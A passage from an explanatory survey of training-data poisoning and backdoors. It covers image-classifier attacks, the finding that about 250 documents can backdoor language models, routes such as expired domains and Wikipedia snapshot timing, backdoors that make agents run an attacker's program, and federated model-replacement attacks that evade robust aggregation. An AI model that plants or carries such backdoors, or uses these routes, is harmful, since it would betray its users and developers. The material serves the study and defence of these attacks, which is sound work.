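The poisons need to outweigh the clean data only in the direction of g_adv. For example, in a model with two parameters, g_adv might be (1, 2) and the clean data might contribute a gradient of (0.5, −0.5). Their inner product is −0.5, so a step of size 0.1 raises the attacker's loss by about 0.05. If the poisons add (0.4, 0.8), the total gradient becomes (0.9, 0.3) and its inner product with g_adv is 1.5, so the same step lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.15.

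Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned for the rest of training and the steps are small enough, the parameters approach a stationary point of the attacker's loss, normally a local minimum. The assumption of lasting alignment is the weak point, because the attacker aligns the gradients for only one value of θ, and the victim's network passes through thousands of others. The alignment did last in their experiments, where the inner product of the attacker's gradient and the training gradient stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data. On clean data it turned negative after an early phase.

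In a CIFAR-10 comparison with 1% of images poisoned and changes of up to 16/255, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time, the Bullseye Polytope objective 3.75% and feature collision 1.25%. These figures depend on the attacker preparing for data augmentation, the random crops and flips that most people apply to images during training. The victim's augmentation cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5% when the attacker ignored it, but the rate was 91.25% when the attacker applied similar crops and flips while making the poisons.

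Gradient matching is also fast enough for large datasets. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet in under four hours on one graphics processor, and estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days. With 0.05% of the images altered by at most 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch misclassified the target 80% of the time.

### Backdoors

A backdoor attacker has to teach the model the general rule that inputs containing the trigger belong to a certain class. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did this by copying some of the training images, adding a trigger to the copies and changing their labels. They assumed that the attacker trains the model for the victim and so can also adjust settings such as the step size, but the backdoor itself comes from the poisoned data.

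Gu and colleagues used one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger on MNIST's handwritten digits. They tested all 90 ways of making the model mistake one digit for another. In every case, the model gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.9% of images with the trigger, while its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They report that a training set with 10% poisoned images was enough. Khan and Abusaqer's later tests on simpler classifiers, described in the previous section, succeeded with 5%.

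A second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The poisoned networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Their accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an ordinary network. Gu and colleagues then put a real yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A poisoned network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

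Testing on clean data can't expose such a backdoor, because no clean image contains the trigger. Gu and colleagues did find signs of the backdoor inside their networks. Some first-layer filters in the digit classifier responded specifically to the trigger, and groups of neurons in the traffic-sign network activated only when the trigger was present.

Part of the backdoor survived retraining of the last three layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%, so the attack caused most of the loss.

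### Why there is room for a trigger

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, explain how a model can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy on clean data. Their simplest case is an overparameterised linear classifier, which has more weights than the clean data can determine. Suppose inputs have d entries but all the clean inputs lie in a smaller space of s dimensions, as happens, for example, when some pixels are black in every image. Let w* be a set of weights in this smaller space that classifies every clean input correctly, predicting +1 when w*·x is positive and −1 when it is negative.

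Take a trigger v of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the clean inputs, and change the weights to w* + cv for some positive number c.

1. For a clean input, v·x = 0, so the score is still w*·x and the prediction is the same as before.
2. For an input with the trigger, x + v, the score is w*·x + c. If c is large enough, the score is positive whatever x is.

A single classifier can therefore be correct on all clean data and wrong on every triggered input from class −1. If the training data include enough triggered examples with the false label +1, a learner that fits all the data will produce a classifier that also mislabels most new inputs with the trigger.

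The attacker doesn't need to know which directions the clean data leave unused. A random direction in d dimensions has, on average, only a fraction s/d of its squared length inside the s-dimensional space of the clean data. With s = 100 and d = 10,000, that is 1%, so a random trigger lies almost entirely outside that space. Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction works with probability at least 1 − q if d is at least of the order of s·log(s/q)/γ², where γ is the distance between the true boundary and the nearest clean inputs. The number of poisoned examples needed doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so they can be a tiny share of the training set.

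These results apply to a learner that accepts any weights that fit the data. Adding cv makes the weight vector longer, so a limit on its length can rule out the backdoor. Manoj and Blum show that if the trigger is no longer than γ and the learner limits the weight vector's length to 1/γ, no permitted classifier can fit a sufficiently poisoned training set with the required margin. That failure would warn only someone who knows γ and has good reason to expect a perfect fit on honest data, which is rare outside theory.

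*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example will plant a backdoor in a linear classifier if the example lies in a direction the clean data don't use and has a strength above 1/√C, where C is the training method's regularisation parameter. The bottom right corner of an MNIST image is such a direction because it is dark in every clean image, as Gu and colleagues checked.

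*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that when data vary in every direction, the most effective trigger lies in the direction in which they vary least. It also finds that strengthening the trigger in the training data makes the attack more successful only up to a point. Beyond that, success falls because the model fits the trigger so easily that the poisoned examples soon stop influencing it. Experiments with a ResNet-18 show the same pattern, although the proofs cover only linear and closely related models.

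### Backdoors with correct labels

Anyone who looked through the data could easily spot the mislabelled images in BadNets. But just adding a trigger to correctly labelled images gives a weak attack. A model can recognise a dog with a patch in the corner from the dog alone, so it is unlikely to learn to rely on the patch.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) describes and tests two ways around this. One, the clean-label backdoor, turns each image into an adversarial example, within the budget, and then adds the patch. The adversarial changes make the dog harder to recognise, so the patch becomes the easier clue.

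The hidden-trigger backdoor uses feature collision to keep the patch out of the training data. To make patched birds pass as dogs, the attacker alters a photograph of a dog, within the budget, until its features match those of a bird with the patch. The image still looks like a dog and is labelled "dog". A model trained on such images learns to associate the features of a patched bird with that label, so after training the attacker can trigger the error by adding the patch to a picture of a bird.

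### How much depends on the training setup

The original papers tested these attacks on different networks, with different budgets and sometimes on very few targets. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt the setups for four of the attacks, ran 100 trials of each on CIFAR-10, and then changed one feature of the setup at a time. The table gives poison success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Share of training data poisoned | Original setup | With data augmentation and a standard optimiser | ResNet-18 as the victim | Feature extractor trained on other data |
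|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0.1% | 92 | 51 | 4 | 16 |
| Convex Polytope | 1% | 88 | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 1% | 86 | 1 | 80 | 2 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 1.6% | 69 | 11 | 18 | 25 |

The 12% for Convex Polytope comes from the paper's appendix, but the main text gives 19%. The ResNet-18 column shows no change for that attack because its original setup already used ResNet-18.

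Every attack became much less effective under data augmentation, which almost everyone who trains an image classifier uses. Limiting changes to the images to 8/255 reduced the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 7%, and that of the clean-label backdoor from 86% to 10%. The original version of feature collision had no fixed limit, and some of its "clean" images were unrecognisable. Even flipping the target image left to right cut the success rate of feature collision to 7% and that of Convex Polytope to 40%, so these attacks depend heavily on the exact target image.

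The share of poisoned data is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, and a success rate at "1% poisoned" means little unless the size of the dataset is also known. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% while they increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor rose from 6% to 92%.

To compare attacks fairly, the paper's benchmark uses a fixed perturbation limit of 8/255 and randomly chosen targets. One part retrains only the last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker knew the feature extractor. Feature collision, Convex Polytope and the two backdoor attacks succeeded in between 2% and 33%, though some figures differ between the paper's tables. Another part trains from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of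 them poisoned. Gradient matching succeeded in 26% of these trials, and no other attack succeeded in more than 3%.

A model is easiest to attack when only its last layer is retrained. The attacker can work out in advance where the poison and the target will lie in feature space, and training can't move them apart because it only shifts a linear boundary. Fine-tuning can separate them by changing the features, but it starts from a network that the attacker may know. Training from scratch starts with random features, so the attacker has to make poisons that work on networks that haven't been trained yet.

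This advantage disappears if the attacker doesn't know the frozen feature extractor. Bullseye Polytope's success rate on the last layer fell from 85% to 8.5% when the victim used a different architecture. Training from scratch isn't reliably safe either. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of from-scratch trials and gradient matching in 32%. With only 25 trials each, the difference may be due to chance.

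An attack can also score low because the attacker hasn't prepared for the victim's network. When Geiping and colleagues ran the from-scratch benchmark themselves, poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded in 8% of trials against VGG11, an older architecture. Poisons made on a mixture of three architectures, including VGG11, succeeded in 35%.

An attacker may struggle to get enough poisons into a dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. No source supplied more than 14, and most supplied far fewer. Clean-label attacks usually draw all their poisons from one class, so a small percentage of the dataset can be a large share of that class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so one class is about 0.1% of the data, and the 0.05% that Geiping and colleagues poisoned amounts to about half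 the images in a class.

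## How many poisoned documents does it take to affect a language model?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, needed a certain share of the training data, sometimes as little as 0.05%. If language models worked the same way, the size of their training sets would protect them, because even 0.1% of a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) is a billion tokens, a lot of text for an outsider to plant.

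### Where poisoned text can enter

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages, with different data for each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people compare answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind people prefer, often by first training a separate "reward model" to predict their choices. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training".

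Anyone who can publish on the web can try to influence pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that post-training data is harder to reach, because companies often check it by hand. Some of this data comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this is.

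An attacker who gains access may not need many poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues describe an attack in which Wan and colleagues used only 100 poisoned instruction examples to give chosen words and phrases negative associations in the language model T5. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the comparisons used to train a reward model, so that a trigger phrase would make the finished chatbot comply with harmful requests. Neither study measured how the attack's success changed with the mix of clean and poisoned data, so neither could show whether the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

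### How an outsider's text gets into a web-scale dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a weakness in the way people assemble large datasets. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a listed domain has expired, an attacker can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. They estimated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined, but none of the captions.

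The other weakness affects Wikipedia, which developers usually get as a periodic snapshot. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot program copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have changed an article just before it was copied. The change would then stay in the snapshot even after editors undid it on the site. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, by a conservative estimate, or about 0.27% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open language model.

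After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six of the ten image datasets adopted integrity checks. The maintainer publishes a digital fingerprint of each file, and the downloader rejects any file that doesn't match. The check stops attackers from replacing images, but it also rejects harmless changes such as resizing. The researchers also warned Wikipedia and suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting long enough for editors to undo malicious changes.

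Wikipedia also makes up only a tiny part of some newer datasets. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset. They studied a route that covers much more of the web, the comment sections of ordinary websites, and estimated the chance that a planted comment would reach the training data:

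1. About 3.4% of 181,857 sampled web pages had a comment section.
2. When the researchers inserted comments into stored copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the step that extracts plain text.
3. About 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%. The true figure could be lower, because the researchers posted nothing on live websites, where spam protection would block some comments. It could also differ with another developer's filters, since the researchers tested only one set. They also ruled out online advertisements as a route, because the advertisements' content is not in the text the crawler saves.

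### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, an amount known as "Chinchilla-optimal" because it makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

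The researchers tried to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into each dataset at random positions and trained 72 models in total, with three runs of each combination.

To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is. For n tokens it equals

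exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token i after seeing the tokens before it. A perplexity of 200 means that the tokens are, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 200 equally likely options. If adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was already noticeably worse.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest. Charts published by Anthropic show that the smallest model was nevertheless the least affected, with an increase of about 240, compared with roughly 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the increase was similar at all four sizes.

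Clean text did little to dilute the attack, at least over a fourfold range of dataset sizes. In the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity began to climb after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the full dataset had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The runs with half and double the data therefore help to rule out another explanation, that larger models may have compensated for the extra clean text because they learn more from each example.

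The researchers then resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The examples were less effective when many appeared in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so putting more examples into one update adds less.

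### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. For every poisoned example, they included one in which the model refused a harmful request that had no trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

They fitted a formula to the success rate s, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

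s = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

As the dataset grows, s stays the same only if 0.86^β · log n stays constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies log n by 5/3, so β must rise by log(5/3) / log(1/0.86), or about 3.4. According to this formula, an attacker facing a dataset a hundred times larger needs only three or four more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit their results, so it is best not to apply this one to much larger datasets.

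The results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the switch to German to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. In datasets of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate 16-fold reduced it from 90 to 20.

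### Can later training remove the poison?

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the switch to German became less reliable over at least 1,700 additional updates, but how quickly depended on how the poisoned data was spread through the earlier training. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero.

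The researchers also imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a similar procedure brought it close to zero in Pythia. These examples directly opposed the behaviour the poison had taught. A developer who did not know what the attacker wanted might have less success.

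Zhang and colleagues had already tested whether poisoning survives post-training, which Souly and colleagues did not do with their gibberish-producing models. They pretrained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then applied instruction tuning and preference training. Three of the four attacks survived. Two were backdoors that made the model produce gibberish or repeat its private instructions when a trigger appeared. The third needed no trigger and made the model favour one product over another or a false claim over a true one. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive.

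The gibberish attack survived at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens. This is roughly consistent with the later experiment, where 420,000 tokens were enough before post-training. But Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so their experiment could not separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

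Backdoors added after pretraining can be more persistent. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models, and Souly and colleagues report that these survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues used a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data, which an outsider would find harder to supply than web pages.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, using a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for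 92.7% of test requests. A model with 600 million parameters did so for 13.1%. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the rate was only 10.5% for the largest model.

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes it look very reliable. A command that appears in 8% of independent attempts will appear at least once in 32 about 93% of the time. The measure is still a realistic one of the danger, because an agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. As with the image backdoors, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

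The largest model still produced the command in some cases when 0.0005% of its pretraining data, about 500,000 tokens, was poisoned. This is close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But all the models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment does not show whether the same number of documents would work in a much larger dataset.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite relationship with model size when they used poisoned data to make models prefer one company or product to a competitor, without any trigger. When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, the preference for the attacker's choice rose by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model (65 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion). After instruction tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of the increase and the largest kept 2.6. Clean instruction data may override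 a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger, since ordinary conversations rarely contain the trigger. Their models were also smaller than most of those in the other studies.

### Why 250 is not a universal number

The study does not show that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any language model, though it is easy to read it that way. In its headline for *Data Poison in LLMs*, heise online wrote that a fixed number of poisoned documents "suffices for an attack". Davies and Gal (2025), who co-wrote the study, said in a short announcement with the same title as the paper that the attack worked "regardless of model size or training data volume". Both statements need to be qualified by the limits of the experiment.

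The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the most advanced models are much larger, and that a backdoor that produces gibberish is much simpler than one that steals data. The affected models wrote normally when the trigger was absent. The study did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and training on clean data weakened its other backdoors.

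The near-constant number of poisoned examples needed can still differ between behaviours and training methods. In one of the Pythia experiments, the model reliably switched to German after four batches of only poisoned examples. Each batch held 1,024, for a total of about 4,000, although packing them together probably made them less effective.

*SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was higher. It fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, trying to plant a backdoor that would make the model use a software tool in a way the attacker had chosen. The backdoor was never reliable with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and reliable backdoors became common only from about 1,000. Clean examples mainly taught the model when to behave normally. Of the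 36 successfully poisoned models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 showed the behaviour on no more than 2% of inputs without the trigger.

Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the poisoned examples were meant to make a model answer in German when the user was called Michael. Training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never produced this behaviour. After 100,000 clean examples with other names or no name were added, the model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time. Without clean data, using twenty times as many poisoned examples raised the rate to at most 4.0%. Perhaps the model learns to use the name only when it can compare examples with and without it. A developer who tests suspicious examples without clean data could wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

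An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general still has to think about shares. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on corrupted text and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. Their results roughly followed

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share of the data (not the perturbation budget) and C and a are positive numbers that depend on the model and how long it has trained. A simple smooth theory predicts a = 2. The clean model is at the lowest point of its loss, so a small move away, proportional to ε, raises the loss in proportion to ε². The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues suggest that rare examples, which carry much of the useful information, may explain the difference. As long as C and a stay the same, a fixed number of bad documents does less general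 damage as the amount of clean text grows. The study did not vary the number and the share separately, so this is an inference from the formula.

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, but a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. Zhang and colleagues note that a filter for high-perplexity text might catch gibberish. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite web text before training, which some developers do to improve the text's quality. Rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims.

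Graf and colleagues estimate a survival rate of 0.13%, so an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. They consider this feasible with automated posting. However, their comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain a small percentage of the poison used in that experiment. Nobody has shown that such short texts would work as well.

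An attacker's main problem may be getting any particular page into the training data, rather than writing enough poisoned documents. Anthropic argues that this is the harder step, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, the researchers poisoned models they were training themselves. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Attackers in the known cases, such as Tay, could influence training more directly because those systems kept learning from their users.

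People publish misleading text in bulk. Graf and colleagues point to networks of automated accounts and comment spam, which spread false or one-sided stories to human readers. Some of that text may end up in training data, even if the people who wrote it never had language models in mind. But if a chatbot repeats one of these stories, that is weak evidence that the text affected its training, because many chatbots search the web while they answer and can repeat a false claim from a page they have just retrieved. To show that poisoning caused the answer, an investigator would need to turn off web search, confirm that the text was in the training data and, ideally, compare the model with one trained without it. Outsiders can rarely do this, because companies seldom publish their training data.

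## What can an attacker do from inside the training process?

Participants in shared training, suppliers of ready-made models and companies that train models for customers can choose a model's parameters directly, which is called model poisoning. They can also interfere with the order of the data or the random numbers that training uses. An attacker who can only plant data has to rely on someone else's training procedure to produce the desired parameters.

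### How one client can control an average

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays on its owners' devices. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word, for example, can learn from what people type without sending their messages to the company. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the participants, called clients. Each client trains it on local data and returns an update, the difference between the new parameters and the old ones. The server then averages the updates. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write this step as

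G_new = G + (η/n) Σᵢ (Lᵢ − G),

where G is the shared model, Lᵢ is client i's version after local training, n is the total number of clients and η is a step size that the server sets. The sum runs over the clients chosen for that round.

If the server accepts updates of any size, a single client can control a plain average. Suppose ten clients each send one number. The nine honest numbers add up to 1.8, and the attacker wants the average to be −5. The total then has to be −50, so the attacker sends −51.8. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove this for any weighted sum ΣλᵢVᵢ of updates Vᵢ with non-zero weights. To make the result equal any chosen U, client n sends

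Vₙ = (U − Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹤ₙ₎ λᵢVᵢ) / λₙ.

The same formula works for a model with millions of parameters, but the attacker has to know every other client's updates, which a real client normally wouldn't.

### Replacing the shared model

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a way around this requirement. Once the shared model has nearly converged, the honest updates mostly cancel out, so the attacker can ignore them. The attacker trains a model X that does the ordinary task well but contains a backdoor, and sends the update (n/η)(X − G). The server multiplies this update by η/n, so the new shared model is approximately X. In their experiments n/η was 100, so the attacker multiplied X − G by 100.

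In one experiment, 100 clients each held part of CIFAR-10, and the attacker taught the model to classify cars with a certain feature, such as green paint, as birds. The attacker doesn't have to modify an image to trigger this backdoor, because some cars are already green. In another experiment, each of 83,293 Reddit users was treated as a client in training a word predictor, and the backdoor made the model complete phrases such as "pasta from Astoria is" with a word of the attacker's choice. In both cases, one malicious update in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded as honest clients continued training, but it lasted longer if the attacker planted it late in training.

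A client who only poisoned its own training data achieved nothing in a single round, because averaging diluted its update. Over repeated rounds, an attacker who used model replacement with 1% of the CIFAR-10 clients did as well as one who poisoned the data of 20%. In the word predictor, model replacement reached a 50% success rate with 8 malicious clients. Data poisoning needed 400 clients to reach the same rate according to one figure in the paper, and about 2,000 according to another.

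### Aggregation rules that resist outliers

Some federated systems protect their users' privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update. The server then can't check individual updates, though one a hundred times too large would otherwise be easy to spot.

A server that sees each client's values can replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which should give a sensible result even if some clients send arbitrary values. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter, so −51.8 has no more effect than any other low number. A trimmed mean discards the most extreme values of each parameter and averages the rest.

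Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, picks one whole update. If up to f of the n clients may be malicious, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and chooses the update with the lowest total. With five updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −50, and f = 1, Krum counts two neighbours for each update. It picks 1.0, which has the lowest total, 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If Krum counted all the distances, one attacker could send an extreme update to drag the overall average far away, and a second could send that average. Krum would then choose the second attacker's update, because the average always has the smallest sum of squared distances.

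Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum chooses an update that, on average, points roughly in the direction of the true gradient if n is greater than 2f + 2 and the honest updates vary little compared with the size of that gradient. The gradient shrinks as the model converges, so the second condition is hardest to meet late in training, when model replacement works best.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a later guarantee for a slightly different version of Krum, as long as fewer than half the clients are malicious. The squared distance between the chosen update and the honest average is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average. With ten clients, the multiplier is 8 if two are malicious and 18 if four are. An attacker therefore can't move the chosen update arbitrarily far from the honest average, but the limit is looser when the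 honest clients disagree more.

### Attacks within the normal spread

The median has a similar weakness, which *Fall of Empires* (2019) illustrates with five numbers. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which came from an honest client but has the opposite sign to the honest average, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

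Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned this weakness into a general attack. They assume that the honest values of each parameter follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In their example, the attacker controls 24 of 50 clients:

1. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest clients with values more extreme than the malicious ones.
2. Two clients are 4% of 50, and 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean.
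3. All 24 malicious clients therefore send μ + 1.75σ for every parameter.

Only 26 of the 50 clients are honest, and 4% of 26 is about one, so the median will often fall slightly short of μ + 1.75σ. It will still be near the top of the honest range.

The same values can get past Krum. An honest update has so many parameters that some are usually far from the mean, so a malicious update that is slightly off in every parameter can be closer to the other updates overall. The attacker can estimate μ and σ from the data on the corrupted clients, without seeing the honest updates. This depends on all clients having similar data, which is common when one company divides its own training among many machines but not when the clients are people's phones. Baruch and colleagues report that corrupting 20% of clients reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%, and that they could also plant backdoors without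 reducing accuracy.

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), optimised attacks substantially raised the error rates of models trained with four supposedly robust methods. Two defences adapted from those used against data poisoning helped in only some cases.

Robust aggregation rules can make a backdoor easier to plant. Near convergence, Krum tends to choose updates close to the current model, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues could submit a backdoored model close to it without any scaling, and Krum selected it as the new global model. The median protects against model replacement, but it also discards unusual honest updates. In their word predictor, it lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present. They also tested a server that limits the size of each update and adds random noise. The attack still worked if the attacker controlled at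 least 5% of the clients in a round, and settings strict enough to stop it greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

### How realistic are these attacks?

Recent papers disagree about how much of this would happen outside a laboratory. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) argues that researchers often assume an unrealistically high share of malicious clients, which misrepresents how effective the attacks are in practice. In its experiments, scaling up an update could noticeably reduce ordinary accuracy, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden should avoid it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no such loss, so the effect may depend on the setup. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as effective but less realistic than sending smaller backdoored updates over many rounds.

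*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes one of the assumptions that made earlier attacks look impractical. Its malicious clients don't communicate, see anyone else's updates or know which defence the server uses. *XFED* reports that the attack still bypassed eight defences on six benchmark datasets. But the attacker has to compromise the clients first, and Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks on a federated model's general accuracy usually require compromising a large percentage of them. None of the real poisoning incidents they document involved federated learning.

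### When the clients train adversarially

In federated adversarial training, each client helps make the shared model robust to altered inputs. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues introduced the method in *FAT* (2020). In *SAFE* (2026), which applies it to brain-computer interfaces, each client generates adversarial examples from its own data, trains on them, and sends its parameters to the server for averaging. The clients find each alteration with a single gradient step to save computation. According to *CalFAT* (2022), clients in the original method alter only some of their examples, which keeps training stable.

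Federated adversarial training places no limit on a malicious client. Its perturbation budget limits only changes to inputs, whereas a malicious update changes the parameters directly. If 99 clients train adversarially and the hundredth sends the update 100(X − G), where G is the current global model and X is the model the attacker wants, the server still gets approximately X after averaging. The hundredth client can also skip adversarial training altogether, and the server cannot detect this from the parameters alone.

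*Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) uses model replacement to remove the shared model's robustness. One client swaps the shared model for one that has had only ordinary training. Since an attacker is unlikely to have such a model ready, the paper also examines how a few cooperating clients can extract one from the robust model during training. A test of clean accuracy could easily miss the swap, because ordinary training usually gives higher clean accuracy than adversarial training.

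Combining adversarial training with robust aggregation creates further problems. *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (2022) cites a study by Lee in which robust aggregation rules substantially reduced the model's robustness to altered inputs. It also cites evidence that adversarial training increases the differences between clients, which would probably widen the spread of honest updates and make malicious ones harder to spot. Zizzo and colleagues included clients that try to stop the model from converging, but the method was designed to resist test-time attacks.

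### Tampered models and reordered data

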